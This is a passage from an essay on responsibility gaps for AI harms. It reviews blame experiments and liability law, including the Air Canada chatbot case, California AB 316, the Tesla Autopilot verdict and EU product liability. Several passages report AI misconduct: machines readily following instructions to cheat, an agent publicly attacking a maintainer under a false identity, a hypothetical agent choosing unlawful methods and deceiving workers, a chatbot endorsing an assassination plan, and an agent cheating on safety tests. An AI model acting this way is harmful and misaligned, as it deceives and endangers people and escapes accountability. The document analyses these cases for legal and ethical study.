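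Their evidence is weaker than it sounds. On average, nobody lost money after a failure, so what they call avoiding punishment was getting a larger reward. They also found a significant benefit from delegating to the algorithm and no significant benefit from delegating to a person, but did not report a test of whether the two benefits differ. The benefit was about 44 cents with the algorithm and 10 cents with a person. From their figures, we estimate that this 34-cent difference has a margin of sampling error of about 53 cents in either direction, so it could easily be due to chance.

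Participants did not take much advantage of the leniency either. In the algorithm group, 56 per cent delegated, compared with 46 per cent in the human group, a difference that could also be due to chance. Participants mostly delegated when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles.

People may avoid handing decisions to machines even when the decisions are unpleasant. Maasland and Weißmüller (2022), in *Blame the Machine?*, asked 288 people in Germany, mostly young professionals and graduate students, to imagine choosing which employees to promote or dismiss. Participants showed some tendency to leave dismissals to an algorithm more often than promotions, but this depended heavily on whether they had tried the algorithm first and how much they trusted it. Their general reluctance to use algorithms outweighed any wish to avoid blame.

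The temptation seems stronger when people can profit from a machine's dishonesty. Nils Köbis and colleagues reported 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Nature, 2025). In the basic task, participants saw the result of a die roll and earned more for reporting a higher number. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported it themselves, but only 12 to 16 per cent were honest when they delegated the reporting to a machine by choosing a goal for it, anywhere from maximum accuracy to maximum profit.

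People who give a machine a goal can profit from its lie without lying themselves or asking it to lie. Participants who had to give the machine explicit rules, and so had to spell out any cheating, were much more honest than those who set a goal. Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language for human and machine agents. The machines were far more likely than the humans to follow instructions to cheat outright.

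These experiments measured dishonesty, not blame, but together with the hacking study they suggest that people who expect a machine to do wrong may avoid some of the blame by making a vague request. Henry Brown was blamed much less when he asked vaguely for money than when he ordered a crime, and Köbis and colleagues found that people choose vague goals when they want a machine to cheat for them. Observers who see only the request cannot easily tell an innocent user from one who knew what the machine would do.

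### The retribution gap

Danaher, who now welcomes some responsibility gaps, argued in 2016 that such gaps would clash with human psychology. He holds that people are retributivists, who want to find and punish a wrongdoer whenever somebody causes harm. A responsibility gap would therefore lead to a retribution gap, in which people demand punishment but nobody deserves it.

This argument adds a psychological claim to Matthias and Sparrow's moral one. Danaher thinks people may respond by punishing someone who does not deserve it, such as a careful programmer. Companies might also encourage the public to blame machines. If the desire for punishment often goes unsatisfied, people may lose trust in the law. Danaher, who believes that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, also worries that people who reject this view would gain influence.

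To test the psychological claim, Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, gave 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany a story based on an example of Sparrow's. A general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but its pilot bombs surrendering soldiers instead. The pilot is either an experienced human or an AI system described as fully capable of making its own decisions. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the bombing was and how morally responsible the pilot and the general were.

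Participants thought the bombing was about equally wrong in both versions. They held the AI, EMEX2, less responsible than Woods, by between 0.6 and 1.2 standard deviations depending on the country. But EMEX2's responsibility rating was still above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and close to it in Japan. Participants therefore had no great difficulty with the idea that a machine could be morally responsible, although Sparrow expected people to resist it.

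In all three countries, participants held the general more responsible for sending EMEX2 than for sending Woods. This runs counter to Kneer and Christen's warning that commanders might partly escape blame by using AI. Still, participants held the general less responsible for EMEX2's bombing than they held Woods for carrying out the same attack. The general's higher ratings in the AI version roughly offset the pilot's lower ones, so the average responsibility of the two did not differ significantly between versions.

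This seems to contradict Feier and colleagues, whose participants judged people less harshly if they had delegated to an algorithm. But one harm was a war crime and the other was the loss of a few euros. A general who sends a human pilot can also blame the pilot for knowingly breaking the law. A participant who delegates logic puzzles has less need for such an excuse.

Kneer and Christen conclude that Danaher's psychological claim seems to be right. Their results show that people still hold someone responsible when a machine does the killing, and that they assign part of that responsibility to a machine nobody can meaningfully punish. But Kneer and Christen asked participants about responsibility, not punishment, so a participant could call EMEX2 responsible and be content to have engineers dismantle it. The experiment also doesn't show that people would stay angry or lose trust in the courts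 if nobody went to prison. The philosopher Steven Kraaijeveld separately objects that a desire for retribution does not justify inflicting it when the harm came from a machine. On this view, people should learn to control the desire.

Carro and Lagnado's participants went on holding users and developers responsible even when the AI had acted by itself. Carro and Lagnado misunderstand the responsibility gap when they think this finding runs counter to it. Matthias and Sparrow argued that such blame would be undeserved, not that people would stop blaming one another. If Matthias and Sparrow are right, the participants' willingness to blame Henry Brown makes the problem worse. If Köhler is right that people must answer for using risky machines carelessly, much of the blame for the developer who skipped the safety tests was fair.

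### Feeling responsible for one's own decisions

Blaming a fictional general is very different from feeling guilty about one's own work. Nyilasy and colleagues tried to compare the two in a study of 601 people. Some imagined themselves on the lending team, while others judged an employee called Jo. The first group rated their own responsibility 8 to 10 points lower than the second group rated Jo's, which reflects the usual tendency to be lenient with oneself. Working with AI raised responsibility scores in both groups by about 10 points.

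But these participants had not refused anyone a loan. Real loan officers might fear for their jobs, or remember having doubts about an application and saying nothing. They might also convince themselves that the machine was at fault. Joo describes research by Mengchen Dong and Konrad Bocian (2024) in which people attributed responsibility to AI for their own transgressions but not for other people's.

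That result conflicts with the one from Nyilasy and colleagues, and the difference may depend on what participants knew. People who know they did something wrong have a motive to look for an excuse, while people who know only that someone on their team made a mistake may assume by default that humans are in charge.

Christina Strobel and Oliver Kirchkamp had people make a real decision in a dictator game, in which one person decides how to split some money and the recipient has no say. In this version, participants shared the decision with either another person or a machine. According to Feier and colleagues, they felt about equally responsible and equally guilty in both cases. They were slightly less selfish when sharing the decision with a machine, but that difference was not statistically significant either. If this result applies to banks, officers who work with a model may feel no more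 guilty than officers who work with a colleague, although the public may blame them more.

### What people who work with AI say about accountability

Experiments on the public leave out the people who build and advise on AI systems, who know more about the systems and may one day have to answer for them. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) uses interviews with 27 such professionals and a review of 15 academic papers to list the conditions that make accountability impossible. Thirteen of the interviewees had technical jobs, seven worked in law, and seven studied AI's place in society or had similar roles.

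Two of the 20 conditions on the list came only from the interviews. The first is that certain parties cannot be punished, which some interviewees asserted without explaining what characteristics a party needs for punishment to work. The second is that some practitioners did not know about accountability standards or had no contact with them. Academic writers on the subject had missed this second condition, perhaps because they assume that everyone in the industry reads the same guidelines they do.

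Nguyen and colleagues argue that in some arrangements, such conditions make it impossible, not just difficult, for anyone to answer for what happened, as long as the arrangement stays the same. That qualification weakens the claim considerably, because a company could change the arrangement with fairly modest effort by teaching its engineers the relevant standards. The evidence is also limited, since Nguyen and colleagues originally collected the interviews for a broader project and recruited people through LinkedIn and personal contacts. The answers show what these professionals believe about accountability, which may differ from what a regulator could achieve.

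Nguyen and colleagues tried out their list of 20 conditions on OpenClaw, free software for running AI agents. An OpenClaw agent had publicly attacked a maintainer of an open-source project who had rejected the agent's code. The agent used an invented human identity, and nobody could identify its operator, so the maintainer could name only the AI. Nguyen and colleagues found 17 of the 20 conditions in this system.

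Somebody had set up the agent and released it under a false name, and that person could have explained why, so the case is not the perfect responsibility gap it first appears to be. The maintainer's problem was finding that person. A rule requiring operators to register their agents would have given the maintainer someone to question, though nobody would have learned from it why the agent wrote what it did.

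## How the law assigns responsibility for unpredictable machines

A court can order someone to pay for an accident only if the injured person, called the claimant, proves certain facts. The required facts depend on the legal rule, and some old rules make people pay for harm they could neither predict nor prevent.

### What a claimant must prove

The details vary between countries, but negligence law usually makes people pay for harm caused by their carelessness, and product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products. Under strict liability, people pay for harm from certain dangerous things even if they were careful. Vicarious liability makes one party, usually an employer, pay for another's wrong.

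| Rule | What the claimant must prove | What opacity makes hard to prove | Whether weak control helps the defendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, and foreseeable harm that resulted | The lack of care and the cause | Often |
| Product liability | A defect, harm, and a causal link between them | The defect and the cause | Sometimes |
| Strict liability | Harm caused by something the rule covers | The cause | Hardly ever |
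| Vicarious liability | A legal wrong by an employee in the course of the job | Whether the employee did wrong | Hardly ever |

If a refused applicant sues the vendor of the bank's lending model for negligence, and the court accepts that the vendor owed applicants a duty of care, the applicant must identify a precaution that a careful vendor would have taken, such as training the model on more recent records. The applicant must also show that the precaution would probably have changed the result. Anyone can check this for a scorecard by redoing the sum, but for a neural network an expert might have to retrain the model, which could cost more than the loan.

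Lack of control matters instead to whether the maker was careless. The maker of Matthias's robot dog could argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen the galloping. But this defence can fail if the kind of injury was foreseeable, even if the way it happened was not. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a British case of 1963, Post Office workers left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. Nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but the House of Lords held the Post Office liable because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could play with them. A court could similarly find it foreseeable that a heavy moving toy might hit a child, whatever its gait.

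### Elephants and bus drivers

The strict rule for dangerous animals removes even that defence. In 1957 an English court heard the case of Bullu, a circus elephant that was frightened by a small dog, chased it and knocked down a booth, injuring a woman inside. The judge thought Bullu no more dangerous than a cow, but the circus still had to pay because elephants as a species are dangerous and people keep them at their own risk. For tamer species, English law generally requires proof that the keeper knew about the particular animal's dangerous habits.

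Employers are in a similar position. In an 1862 case, a London bus company had ordered its drivers not to race or obstruct other buses, but one did so and damaged a rival's bus. The company had to pay because he was doing the job it employed him to do, even if in a forbidden way. Neither rule depends on the keeper or employer having controlled every movement. The usual justifications are that whoever profits from a risky activity should bear its costs, and that keepers and employers are well placed to reduce the risk or insure against it.

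Neither strict liability for dangerous animals nor vicarious liability for employees fits AI neatly. Legislators would have to decide which AI systems are dangerous enough for strict liability. Vicarious liability requires an employee to have done something legally wrong, and software has no legal duties to breach. Replacing a person with a machine can therefore make compensation harder to win. If a loan officer's carelessness harms an applicant, the bank may have to pay even if it trained the officer well. If a model makes the same mistake, the applicant may have to prove that the bank itself was careless. In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission recommended that anyone who uses a machine in place of a human helper should be liable for it on the same terms.

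### Air Canada and its chatbot

After their grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that passengers could apply up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, but it linked to a page with the airline's policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada refused a refund, and Moffatt brought a small claim in British Columbia.

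In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for misleading information from its chatbot. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed them a duty of care, that it negligently gave them misleading information, and that they reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this argument implied the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", a phrase commentators often misattribute to the airline. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website. The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

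Air Canada's own web page showed that the chatbot's answer was wrong, so Rivers did not need to know how the chatbot worked. The airline offered no evidence about that. Medsker and Virmani (2026) observe in *The accountability vacuum* that few failures of AI agents are this simple, with an identifiable victim, a distinct loss and a single chain of causes. A small-claims decision also does not bind other courts.

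### California's ban on blaming the machine

California has made Rivers's answer law. The governor signed AB 316 in October 2025, according to the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), and it took effect in January 2026. Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code bars a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

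The ban is a precaution, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, found no example of a defendant winning with this argument. Two business groups objected that the bill might keep out any evidence of how an AI system had behaved, even if it bore on what caused the harm or who else was at fault. According to the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025), senators then amended the bill to clarify which defences and evidence it allowed. The final text permits every other defence, as well as evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people.

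These exceptions leave much of Matthias's argument intact. The vendor of a lending model can no longer defend itself in a California court by arguing that the model acted on its own, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the model did, or that the bank was more at fault. Claimants must still prove everything they had to prove before, so it is no easier to show that the vendor was careless.

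### Tesla and the driver who dropped his phone

Defendants more often blame a person than a machine. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which helps with steering and speed but requires the driver to pay attention. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, who was standing beside the parked car, and severely injured her companion, Dillon Angulo.

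Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the two theories of defective design that the judge allowed the jury to consider. The first was that drivers could turn on Autopilot where it was not designed to work, including on this road, although the instructions warned against it. The second was that Autopilot did too little to make drivers pay attention. When McGee ignored its warnings, the system shut itself off, but he could restore it by shifting into park and then back into drive. This had happened 23 times in three months, including once on the day of the crash. An expert for the claimants testified that a longer lockout would have prevented the crash.

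Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and had neither read nor followed its warnings. Tesla added that no car in 2019 could have prevented the accident. The jury assigned 33 per cent of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to McGee, according to Singleton Schreiber, a law firm representing the claimants. Tesla's share of the compensation came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. WSHB, a law firm that defends companies, calls the verdict of 1 August 2025 the first in the United States to hold Tesla liable for a death linked directly to Autopilot.

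The claimants criticised choices that people at Tesla had made, such as where the system would switch on and how long it stayed off after a driver ignored it, so they did not have to explain what any neural network had computed. Claimants can often avoid the problem of opacity this way if there is a human choice to criticise.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict (Jenkins, 2026, *US judge upholds $243 million verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*). Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the verdict penalises a company for adding one safety feature without adding several more. The Chamber warns that a car designed to brake for objects outside its lane would sometimes brake unnecessarily and could be hit from behind. This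 is a reasonable objection to requiring such brakes, but it doesn't apply to locking drivers out of Autopilot for longer.

Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury found the driver primarily responsible, but Tesla could still have deserved punishment too. A better argument for Tesla is that Florida allows punitive damages against manufacturers only for a disregard for human life comparable to manslaughter. The appeal court may therefore uphold the compensation but reduce or remove the $200 million in punitive damages. Electrek reports that a Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems died in committee in March 2026.

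### When the car has no driver

A fully automated car has no driver to share the blame. Britain decided who should pay before such cars were on sale. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victim. The victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, so the difficult technical dispute is between two companies with their own experts.

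Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat commits no offence if an approved car speeds or drives dangerously while driving itself. A company must take responsibility for how the car drives, and regulators can fine it or withdraw its approval. The company commits a crime if it withholds important safety information. The Act is coming into force in stages. Since July 2026, a more limited rule in California has let police send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Before that, officers who stopped such a car had no driver to ticket.

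These laws name in advance someone who must answer for the car, which assigns control where Matthias thought it had been lost. They work because cars already have registration numbers and compulsory insurance, which AI agents lack.

### Europe's new rules on proof

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to a much wider range of machines and counts software as a product. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) gives 9 December as the deadline for member states to put it into national law. People can claim for death, injury, recognised psychological harm, damage to their property and the loss of personal data files. The list does not include a refused loan or the missed meeting in Matthias's elevator example.

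Suppose a company sells a robot dog in France in 2027, and the dog learns to gallop and breaks a child's arm. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, the parents must prove the injury, a defect and a causal link between them, but they don't have to show that the company was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and courts must take into account its ability to go on learning after sale. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

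The company could reply that the dog did not gallop when it left the factory. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose later, but not if the defect is in software they still control. A manufacturer that can send the dog updates has that control.

The company's one remaining defence is to prove that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This defence is the closest European product law comes to accepting Matthias's argument. Its effect will depend on how precisely courts describe the defect. For example, nobody knew that this dog would gallop, but a test could have shown that it was able to reach a dangerous speed.

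Opacity is a greater obstacle when nobody can see what went wrong. Suppose a hospital's program misses a tumour and the patient dies. Every such program misses some tumours, so a single miss does not prove a defect. If the family shows that their claim is plausible, the directive lets them ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose its evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the program was defective. Disclosure can reveal what the manufacturer knows, but it can't explain the miss if the manufacturer doesn't have an explanation either.

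Another presumption covers that situation. If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the family shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it. The manufacturer may then try to disprove it. Suppose that in tests a sound program misses 5 of every 100 tumours of this type, while this one misses 30. The sound program would have found at least 25 of those 30 tumours, so for any one of those patients the chance that the poor performance made the difference is at least 83 per cent. The family can establish this without anyone interpreting the program's internals, although they must still show that earlier treatment would probably have helped.

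The presumption may help claimants more in some countries than in others. In German civil cases, the judge must normally be convinced that a fact is true, so a claimant gains a lot from having to show only that it is likely. Irish courts already decide civil cases on what is more likely than not, so Irish claimants may gain little.

European judges began to relax the rules of proof before AI was a concern. Mondaq describes a 2015 ruling in which a European court let judges treat a pacemaker as defective if it belonged to a group with an unusually high failure rate, without proof that the particular device was faulty. In 2017 the same court allowed judges to use serious, specific and consistent evidence to infer that a vaccine had caused an illness, even when scientists had not agreed on a link.

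The directive also prevents some of the difficulties that arise when several parties share responsibility. A victim can recover full compensation from any liable company, which can then seek contributions from the others. A third party's fault does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. Under these rules, Tesla would have owed Benavides's family and Angulo all of their compensation, roughly three times its share in Florida, but no punitive damages. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any business activity, so it might not cover an agent built with a program like OpenClaw.

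A different law, the AI Liability Directive, could have helped the refused applicant. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a duty of care, and it was reasonably likely that the breach had affected the AI's output, the court would have presumed that it had. Medsker and Virmani report that the Commission has withdrawn the proposal. The applicant can still use laws on discrimination and data protection, and national rules on negligence, but without the help of that presumption.

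### Making the AI a defendant

Another proposal is to give some AI systems legal personality, the status that lets a company own property, owe duties and appear in court under its own name. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treat personality as a bundle of rights and duties that societies can assign separately. An AI could then be sued without having the right to vote, and nobody would have to decide whether it was conscious.

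The main precedent Leibo and colleagues use is maritime law. Shipowners are often abroad or hidden behind several companies, so courts let claimants sue the ship itself. If nobody comes to defend it, the court can sell the ship to pay the debt. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it caused harm, a court could seize its money or "arrest" its software.

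The usual objection to making AI agents legal persons is that this would protect companies. The California committee's analysis quotes the legal scholar Michael Duffy's warning that people and companies that have profited from developing AI might avoid liability for the harm it does. Suppose a company registers its trading agent as a legal person and gives it an account with $10,000, and the agent causes $5 million in losses. If only the agent is liable, its victims recover at most 0.2% of what they lost.

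Legislators could require such agents to carry insurance, but they could require the same of the company without making the agent a legal person. The comparison with ships is also imperfect, because seizing one copy of a program achieves little if another copy is running elsewhere. A ship is valuable and cannot be in two ports at once, so seizing it puts pressure on its owner. Legal personality is most useful for agents that have no owner, and a law that makes someone register and insure every agent would leave fewer of those.

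### Compensation without blame, and crimes without criminals

The circus had to pay for Bullu's rampage although it had done nothing wrong, so an order to pay compensation does not show that anyone deserved blame. A finding of negligence does not always show blame either. English law holds learner drivers to the standard of competent ones, so a learner can be negligent while doing their best.

Criminal law is closer to the philosophers' conditions. Serious crimes usually require intent or recklessness (knowingly taking an unjustified risk). *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes how an AI agent might cause a crime that no one is guilty of. A user gives the agent a lawful goal. The agent chooses an unlawful method and hires people through an online job platform, each for a task that looks innocent. A courier who unknowingly carries stolen goods lacks a guilty mind. Normally the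 person who deceived the courier would be guilty, but here the deceiver is software, which cannot legally have criminal intent.

Courts have already dealt with a simpler case. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told a companion chatbot that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, and it replied, "That's very wise." He later broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow. Krook thinks a human who encouraged him like this would probably have been guilty as an accessory. The judge did not decide whether the chatbot was culpable or consider the liability of the company behind it. The case was simpler than Krook's example because Chail was plainly a criminal, and there may be no such person in Krook's example.

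Krook rejects punishing the AI as impractical and proposes new offences for people. The first is an intent-based offence for users who deliberately get round an agent's safeguards. Users and hired workers would also be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and developers would be strictly liable for harm to the public at large. The first offence is easy to justify because it punishes people for something they meant to do. Existing law on recklessness could cover many other users. For example, someone who leaves an agent in charge of a bank account, knowing that it cheated in half of its published safety tests, can hardly deny knowing of a risk.

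Strict criminal liability for hired workers is much harder to defend. A circus can insure against the harm its elephant does and pass the cost on to its customers, but a courier cannot insure against a conviction. If the courier had no reason to suspect what was in the parcel, the law would punish a blameless person because it could not punish the agent that planned the crime.
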